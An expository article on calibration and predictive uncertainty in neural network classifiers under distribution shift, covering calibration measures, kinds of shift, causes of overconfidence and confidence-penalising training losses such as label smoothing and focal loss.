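# Training methods for reliable uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

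## What predictive uncertainty is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples with known answers. They pick a class and also give every class a probability. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt that those probabilities express. Probabilities are more useful to a hospital than the chosen class alone, because it can send doubtful scans to a radiologist, or order a biopsy at a 10% chance of cancer and skip it at 0.1%.

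This works only while the probabilities are accurate, and they tend to become less accurate when the data change. Developers usually test a network on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. The data may change later, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company sells the model in another country. Any such difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is a distribution shift. The correct answers for shifted data are still among the classes the model was trained on.

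Researchers have tried to keep networks' probabilities reliable under distribution shift by penalising overconfidence, altering the training inputs, averaging several networks, or building networks that detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was to their knowledge the first rigorous large-scale comparison of such methods under shift, and many later studies use their set-up and measures.

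### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $K$ is the number of classes. If a tumour detector produces a logit of 2.94 for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", the probability of a tumour is 19/(19 + 1), or 95%, because $e^{2.94}$ is about 19. The model's confidence is the probability of the top class.

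Nothing in the formula makes that 95% true. The softmax guarantees positive numbers that add up to one, and that is all it guarantees. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the condition for the top class roughly as

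$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. A stricter version requires the probabilities of all the classes to match the observed frequencies. The most popular measure checks only the top class.

Calibration depends on both the model and the population of inputs. If the population changes, the model's probabilities can become miscalibrated even though its weights stay the same.

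### Two sources of doubt

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more relevant data. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the information available at the time of prediction does not determine the outcome. For example, someone new to a city who has never seen the bus timetable is unsure when the next bus will come. A month of waiting would reduce her epistemic uncertainty by teaching her that a bus comes about every twelve minutes, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain because traffic makes each bus a little early or late.

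Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks*, trace aleatoric uncertainty to sources such as low image resolution, sensor noise and wrong labels. In one of their examples, the temperature may be nearly the same in a city and in a forest. A network given only temperature readings then cannot tell the two places apart, however many readings it is trained on. A camera could provide the missing information, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of input.

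A single softmax output combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A predicted 50% chance of a tumour may mean that the scan is too blurred for anyone to decide (aleatoric), or that the training set contained no similar scans (epistemic). Epistemic uncertainty should increase under distribution shift, but the softmax output alone does not show whether it has.

### How data change

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ (say, scans) and answers $y$ (diagnoses) factors in two ways: $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The common kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for these shifts and examples of their clinical causes.

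Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but the relation between input and answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. New scanners and new patient groups are the usual examples. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a model that learns to outline brain tumours from scans of mostly older patients on a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine and is then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. They prefer to treat the change of machine separately from the change in age mix, because the first alters the measurement and the second alters the anatomy. They argue that if only the patients change, a predictor estimated in one place is equally valid in the other, provided the model is not too simple and its training data cover the range of the new patients. That is a lot to require, and nothing guarantees the model's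 behaviour outside the range of its training data.

**Label shift** changes how common each answer is, meaning that $P(y)$ differs but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Medical papers call it prevalence shift. It occurs, for example, when a model moves from a cancer centre to a screening clinic, where tumours are rarer but look the same on a scan. This alone can ruin calibration. If half of the scans at the cancer centre show a tumour and the model correctly gives one scan a 95% probability of showing one, the odds are 19 to 1. At a clinic where one scan in ten shows a tumour, Bayes' rule divides those odds by nine, so the correct probability for the same image is 68%. Label shift also affects the model's choice of answer. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that the standard rule of picking the most probable class is highly sensitive to such a change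 because it relies on calibrated scores.

**Concept shift** is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input can have a different correct answer. For example, two hospitals may grade the same lesion on different scales, or one may use labels from senior radiologists and the other labels from trainees. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless one knows how the labelling changed, and expect that part of the data may have to be relabelled. A method that only detects unfamiliar inputs can miss concept shift, because the images may look exactly as before.

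**Unrelated inputs** belong to none of the model's classes, and papers often call them semantic out-of-distribution data. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a bird. Similarly, a hospital's chest X-ray model might receive an X-ray of a knee. Its softmax would still assign probabilities to "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" that sum to one. Accuracy can't be measured on such inputs because no available class is correct, so Ovadia and colleagues look only at whether confidence falls.

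In practice, several kinds of distribution shift usually occur together. In the chest X-ray task in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the scanners, the patients and the prevalence of disease all differ between the two data sources. It is hard to separate the causes afterwards. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image appearance can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and that a remedy for one can fail under the other.

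### Three measures and their blind spots

With a finite test set, few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the definition of calibration directly. The usual way round this is to sort the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

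$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison as a picture, with one bar per bin.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose the bin from 80% to 90% holds as many answers at 81% confidence as at 89%, and the model is right on 89% of the former and 81% of the latter. Both groups are off by eight points, yet the bin averages 85% confidence and 85% accuracy, so its gap is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can lower the apparent error of the underlying distribution but never raise it. Very narrow bins can make the error look too large because they hold so few answers. A bin with a single answer at 95% confidence shows a gap of 5 points if the answer is right and 95 points if it is wrong, even for a perfectly calibrated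 model.

How much the number of bins affects ECE depends on the data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences cluster at a few round values such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers into another bin. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label every pixel of an image and found that the ECE of most methods barely changed between 20 and 50 bins, while the ranking of methods stayed the same. The enormous number of pixel predictions probably makes ECE less sensitive to the bins. A large difference in ECE between two training methods is therefore likely to be real, but a small difference on a small test set may come from the choice of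 bins.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that bins with equal numbers of predictions give a less biased estimate of ECE than bins of equal width. However, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of ECE from finite data without further assumptions.

ECE has a worse flaw, which no choice of bins can fix. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model that always returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Suppose 5% of scans show a tumour, and a model gives every scan a 5% chance of one regardless of the image. It answers "healthy" with 95% confidence each time and is right 95% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though it never finds a tumour.

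Proper scoring rules are harder to satisfy with a trick of this sort. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{nk} - y_{nk})^2$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. (Some papers omit the division by $K$, which doubles every two-class figure.) A short calculation shows why the score is proper. If an answer is right with true probability $q$ and a two-class model states $p$, the expected score is

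$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The second depends on how hard the cases are for the model, and changing the stated confidence cannot remove it. The Brier score therefore combines accuracy and calibration, and the total does not show which of them is poor. It also barely penalizes errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000 and the model predicts one in 100,000, the miscalibration penalty is about one millionth.

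The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the correct class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n(y_n)$$

Negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, and its penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer has a loss of 3.0 at 95% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. The heavy penalty suits settings where a confident error would be disastrous. But it also lets a few extreme predictions dominate the average, which is the drawback Ovadia and colleagues list.

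### One model at two hospitals

A model that labels scans "tumour" or "healthy" might give each prediction 95% confidence on 1,000 scans at its home hospital and get 950 right. On 1,000 scans at a new hospital, it might again give each prediction 95% confidence but get 800 right.

All the predictions fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is $|0.95 - 0.95| = 0$ at the home hospital and $|0.80 - 0.95| = 0.15$ at the new one. For the Brier score, a correct prediction has a squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and a wrong one has $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The average is $0.95 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 \times 0.9025 = 0.0475$ at the home hospital and $0.80 \times 0.0025 + 0.20 \times 0.9025 = 0.1825$ at the new one. The last column of the table shows what the scores at the new hospital would be if the model made the same errors with 80% confidence.

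| | Home hospital | New hospital | New hospital, stating 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate a doctor would expect | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Actual error rate | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.1825 | 0.1600 |
| NLL | 0.199 | 0.640 | 0.500 |

A doctor at the new hospital who takes the 95% at face value expects 50 errors in 1,000 scans and gets 200. ECE measures this gap directly. The Brier score nearly quadruples, but mostly because the model is less accurate there. Calibrated probabilities would have lowered the score only from 0.1825 to 0.1600. The useless model that calls every scan healthy at 95%, at a hospital where 5% of scans show a tumour, has the same ECE, Brier score and NLL as the model in the home column, because none of the three averages depends on which patients the errors affect.

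Covariate shift alone can cause this drop in accuracy. Suppose 80% of the scans at the home hospital are easy and the model is right on 99% of them, while the other 20% are hard and it is right on 79%, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If 95% of the scans at the new hospital are hard, accuracy falls to 80%. A model that reports 95% confidence on every scan is underconfident on easy scans and overconfident on hard ones, but at the home hospital these errors cancel on average.

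Recalibration is any adjustment of a trained model's probabilities that leaves its weights unchanged. A common form is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen after training to minimise NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the model's answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised the method for neural networks, reporting that it was the simplest of those tested and often the most effective. In the hospital example, a $T$ of about 2.1 would lower 95% confidence to 80%, but finding that value requires labelled scans from the new hospital.

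Selective classification lets a model decline to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. If the new hospital sends every scan below 90% confidence to a radiologist, coverage is 100% because no scan falls below that threshold, and the radiologist sees none of the 200 errors.

### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Testing a method under shift requires changed data with known answers. An easy way to get such data is to corrupt existing test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity. The types include simulated fog, generated separately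 for each image, frost on the lens and camera shake. CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because a network's performance on a kind of blur it has already learned is little evidence of how it will handle unexpected changes.

Corrupting images preserves their labels and lets researchers control the severity of the damage. Ovadia and colleagues tested each method on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity, 80 settings in all, which let them plot how calibration worsens as severity increases.

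Natural shifts are those that occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets of natural shifts, assembled with the help of specialists in each field. Every example is tagged with the hospital, camera, region or user it came from. In the wildlife dataset iWildCam, the test photographs cover 182 species and come from camera sites that are not in the training set. The tumour dataset Camelyon17 contains small patches cut from slides of lymph nodes. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), it has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from a different one, with equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches in both sets. This balance rules out label shift, and earlier work suggests that the patches vary mainly because laboratories stain their slides differently.

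With standard training, accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals to 70.3% at the unseen one. The two results come from different patches, so the gap includes any difference in difficulty between the hospitals. Accuracy at the unseen hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which performance dropped and left out others, such as product reviews from new categories, on which it did not. WILDS can therefore show how much a natural shift can reduce performance, but not how often shifts do so.

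Methods that work on corrupted images may not work on shifts of this kind. A corruption changes only the pixels, whereas a new hospital or camera site can also change which objects appear, how common they are, and their backgrounds, all at once. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes at most weakly predicts robustness to natural ones, and that more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

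Robustness to synthetic corruptions sometimes carries over to natural shifts. Training with artificial blur helps on photographs that are really blurred, and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents selections of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the standard sets do.

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, but the problem also affects calibration because the calibration gap is confidence minus accuracy. If we cannot predict from corrupted images how far accuracy will fall at a new hospital, we also cannot predict whether confidence will fall with it. Roschewitz and colleagues cite this doubt as their reason for testing calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For years before that, most studies of calibration under shift had used only corrupted images.

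## Why ordinary training makes models overconfident on new data

When a model's accuracy drops on shifted data, its confidence usually drops by less. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six image classifier designs and found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all of them, under both artificial corruptions and natural shifts.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training examples. This can cause overconfidence in three ways. The logits can grow too large, the network can extrapolate badly far from its training data, and it can rely on features that predict the answer only in the place the data came from.

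### Logits that keep growing

Suppose a network has two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The cross-entropy of one example is then

$$\ell(m) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

A margin of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127. Multiplying all the logits by three raises the margin to 6 and the probability to 99.75%, and lowers the loss to 0.0025. The loss is about fifty times smaller, even though the network predicts the same class and has learned nothing new about the image. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all the margins are positive, so scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every example, and no finite scale minimizes it.

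Those high probabilities are consistent with a proper scoring rule because they are accurate on the training set. A network that gets every training example right is 100% accurate on them, so 100% is the calibrated confidence for those examples. That is too high for new examples, because the network gets some of them wrong. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in building 3D scenes from images, where a confidence output trained to the optimum of its loss was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out ones.

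Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this growth is for linear classifiers, on data that such a classifier can separate without error. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed vector that defines the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ is a remainder that grows far more slowly. The direction of the weights settles down while their length increases without limit. The classifier's answers depend only on the direction, but its confidence also depends on the length. Growth is slow, since doubling $\log t$ takes the square of the number of steps, so in practice the logits stay finite and the amount of inflation depends on how long training goes on.

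The result extends to softmax cross-entropy with many classes. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove it only in special cases, such as training a single layer. However, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) behaved similarly when trained on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the length of its weights doubled and its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out loss nevertheless rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network became much more confident in the mistakes it still made.

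Larger logits are more harmful on shifted data because they make the network more confident in its wrong answers, and more of its answers are wrong. If a new scanner changes an image so much that its margin becomes −1, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 73%. If training had tripled all the logits, that probability would be 95%.

In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* linked this mechanism to the networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an older 5-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was far too confident. ECE rose with depth and width and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Late in training, the networks' error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while their NLL got worse. The paper does not claim that size or weak weight decay causes miscalibration, but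 the results are what we would expect if large networks fit their training data easily and then keep enlarging their logits.

Some later architectures do not fit this account. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Two families without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly on corrupted images. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on in-distribution data but better under shift, so size alone does not make a model overconfident on new data.

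Hekler and colleagues found that some newer models are underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its confidence was too low. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer models had been so underconfident that this brought them closer to calibration.

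This advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images of skin lesions. ECE again rose along with the error rate under corruption, even for ConvNeXt. They suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pre-training on similar images. However, when Minderer and colleagues increased one model family's pre-training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images, they found no consistent effect on its in-distribution calibration. Neither study isolates the cause. Long training can also still harm calibration in recent models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a Vision Transformer and the language model Llama3-8B were best calibrated early in training or fine-tuning.

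### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, no unit switches between outputting zero and outputting its input, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

A straight line outwards from the origin (for images, usually an all-black picture) can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate eventually overtakes the others, and its lead grows without limit.

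Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this argument into a theorem. Write the logits in region $l$ as $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. If no $V^l$ contains two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ satisfies

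$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows without limit}$$

"Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. If two classes had identical rows, they would tie throughout a region, but Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound.

For example, take a network whose only input $x$ is the width in centimetres of a shadow on a scan, and whose training scans had shadows of up to 4 cm. It has three ReLUs:

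$$z_{\text{tumour}} = \max(0, x-1) - 0.5\max(0, x-3), \qquad z_{\text{healthy}} = \max(0, 1-x)$$

| Width of shadow | Tumour logit | Healthy logit | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 1 | healthy, 73% |
| 2 cm | 1 | 0 | tumour, 73% |
| 4 cm | 2.5 | 0 | tumour, 92% |
| 10 cm | 5.5 | 0 | tumour, 99.6% |
| 20 cm | 10.5 | 0 | tumour, 99.997% |

No unit switches on or off beyond 3 cm, so from there the tumour logit leads by $0.5x + 0.5$. A 20 cm shadow is more likely to be a metal plate or a faulty detector than a tumour, but the network gives tumour a probability of 99.997%. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the lead, so the network reaches the same probability at 41 cm instead. Because its confidence keeps rising with the size of the shadow, a rule that declines to answer below a confidence threshold will not catch such inputs.

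Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities there, because its units respond to the distance from stored training points and their outputs approach zero as that distance grows. Distance-aware deep networks have a similar property.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least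 98.7% of the images.

Ordinary photographs gave milder results. The network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, where every answer was wrong because CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. A scan from a new hospital is usually much closer to the training data than a house number is to a cat. The theorem therefore probably explains overconfidence on unrelated or broken inputs better than it explains everyday errors on such scans. It also does not cover Vision Transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

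### Features that predict only at the training hospital

A model can be overconfident on familiar-looking inputs even if its logits are the right size. Suppose a hospital puts a metal marker on scans from the ward where most pneumonia patients stay. Half of the training scans come from patients with pneumonia. The marker appears on 90% of the pneumonia scans and 10% of the healthy ones. A shadow on the lung, the real sign of disease, appears on 70% of the pneumonia scans and 30% of the healthy ones. The marker and the shadow are independent given the diagnosis.

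By Bayes' rule, the marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 and the shadow multiplies them by 7/3. A scan with both has odds of 21 to 1, a 95% probability of pneumonia. With the marker but no shadow, the odds are 27 to 7, or a 79% probability. Without the marker, the probability is 21% if the shadow is present and 5% if it is absent, so the model's answer always follows the marker. Another hospital then uses the model, but it puts the same marker on half of all scans, whatever the diagnosis.

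| Scans | Confidence | Accuracy, training hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and shadow agree | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Marker and shadow disagree | 79% | 79% | 30% |
| All scans | 90%, then 87% | 90% | 50% |

Accuracy drops to 50%, but average confidence falls only from 90% to 87%. This small fall occurs because the marker and the shadow now disagree on somewhat more scans. A model that used only the shadow would have had 70% confidence and 70% accuracy at both hospitals. Ordinary training leads the model to rely on the marker because doing so lowers the loss more, and nothing in the training data shows that the marker is unreliable. Formally, this is concept shift, because $P(y \mid x)$ has changed for the same scan, even though doctors still define pneumonia the same way.

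In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A network could tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases. They measured pneumonia detection by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

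Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on scans from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. It scored 0.931 on new scans pooled from both, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the pooled score came from recognising the hospital. That could not help at a third site, Indiana University, where the model scored 0.815. The researchers then resampled the training data so that the cohorts differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on pooled data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

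Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed risk across hospitals and found calibration slopes from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal. Prevalence differed nearly thirtyfold across the hospitals, which probably accounts for part of that range, so the slopes do not show how much of the error came from features of the hospital.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. AUC fell by about 7 to 13 points, though the starting figures come from only 202 images. When the networks were wrong, their average confidence was between 70% and 83%, depending on the network and the disease. The lowest possible confidence was 50%.

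Heat maps of the image areas that influenced one of these networks suggest a reason. The network focused on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections of a collapsed lung and in all 8 of its confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in the training data, possibly because catheter placement causes many of them there. They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive.

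Other datasets contain similar shortcuts. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) attribute the gap between models' high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones to differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that the way a laboratory stains or collects its slides can be a shortcut in Camelyon17.

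### Why the remedies differ

Inflated logits cause overconfidence even on held-out scans from the training hospital, so developers can detect them before they use the model at another hospital. Penalizing confidence during training and applying temperature scaling afterwards both shrink the logits. Neither would fix the pneumonia model, because its logits were correct at the first hospital. Temperature scaling also never changes an answer, so accuracy at the second hospital would stay at 50%.

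Extrapolation errors appear only on inputs unlike the training data. To prevent them, a network must represent how far an input is from the training data, or train on examples of unrelated inputs. These methods would not help with the marker either, because every combination of marker and shadow was common in the training set. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence where they disagree, but networks trained on the same scans may all rely on the marker.

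Dealing with unstable features requires data from several sources or prior knowledge of what will change. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves that certain linear models must give unstable features zero weight if they are calibrated in every training environment and there are roughly as many environments as unstable features. A developer with scans from only one hospital cannot compare calibration across environments, and some shifts are provably undetectable.

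## Penalising confidence and calibration error during training

The least resource-intensive way to address logits that keep growing under cross-entropy is to use a loss that stops rewarding the extra confidence. This requires no new data and does not slow inference. Some of these losses discourage high confidence in general, while others estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy and penalise it. Most improve calibration on in-distribution data, but they are less reliable on shifted data because a loss computed on training examples does not measure the model's accuracy on other distributions.

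### Label smoothing and the entropy penalty

Ordinary cross-entropy compares the network's probabilities with a target that gives the correct class 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that certainty and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$s_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ln p_k$$

Common values of $\alpha$ are 0.05 and 0.1. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, spread $\alpha$ over the wrong classes only, which makes the target 0.90.)

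The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the target. In the ten-class case, this happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss, so the logits can settle at a finite size.

But the probabilities at that optimum are not the true ones. Suppose images of a certain kind belong to class $k$ with true probability $\eta_k$. Averaged over their labels, the smoothed loss is lowest at

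$$p_k = (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

In the ten-class case, a true probability of 100% becomes 91%, and 70% becomes 64%. Label smoothing is therefore not a proper scoring rule. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep plain cross-entropy as the main loss. A network that reached the smoothed optimum would be underconfident on almost everything. Smoothing can still help in practice because it offsets the overconfidence of large networks, which memorise their training labels and then overestimate their accuracy on new images.

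The entropy penalty leaves the labels alone and subtracts a reward for spread-out predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The entropy $H(p)$ is zero when one class has all the probability and has its maximum of $\ln K$ when all classes are equally likely. The loss on a single training image is lowest when $\beta m = 1/p_y$, where $m$ is the lead of the correct logit over the others. With ten classes, the optimal confidence is 99.96% when the weight $\beta$ is 0.1, 90% when it is 0.25 and 48% when it is 1. Developers therefore have to tune $\beta$ on held-out data. The loss rewards spreading probability across classes however certain the true answer is, so the true probabilities do not minimise this loss either.

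Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both pull the predicted distribution $p$ towards the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. Label smoothing amounts to penalising $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)$, and the entropy penalty to penalising $\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\|b) = \sum_k a_k \ln(a_k/b_k)$, is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)$ grows without limit as any class's predicted probability approaches zero, so label smoothing heavily penalises a network for ruling out even a clearly wrong class, while the entropy penalty adds very little for doing so.

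### Focal loss

Researchers first used focal loss to train object detectors, for which easy examples of one class vastly outnumber the rest. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the slope of the focal loss with respect to the last layer's weights is the slope of cross-entropy times

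$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | Slope relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.303 | 1.679 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.00000001 | 0.000004 |

At 90% confidence in the correct class, the focal loss gradient is less than 0.5% of the cross-entropy gradient. With one-hot labels, however, the gradient never reverses and the loss is still lowest at 100% confidence. Focal loss therefore slows the growth of the logits but, unlike label smoothing, does not limit it.

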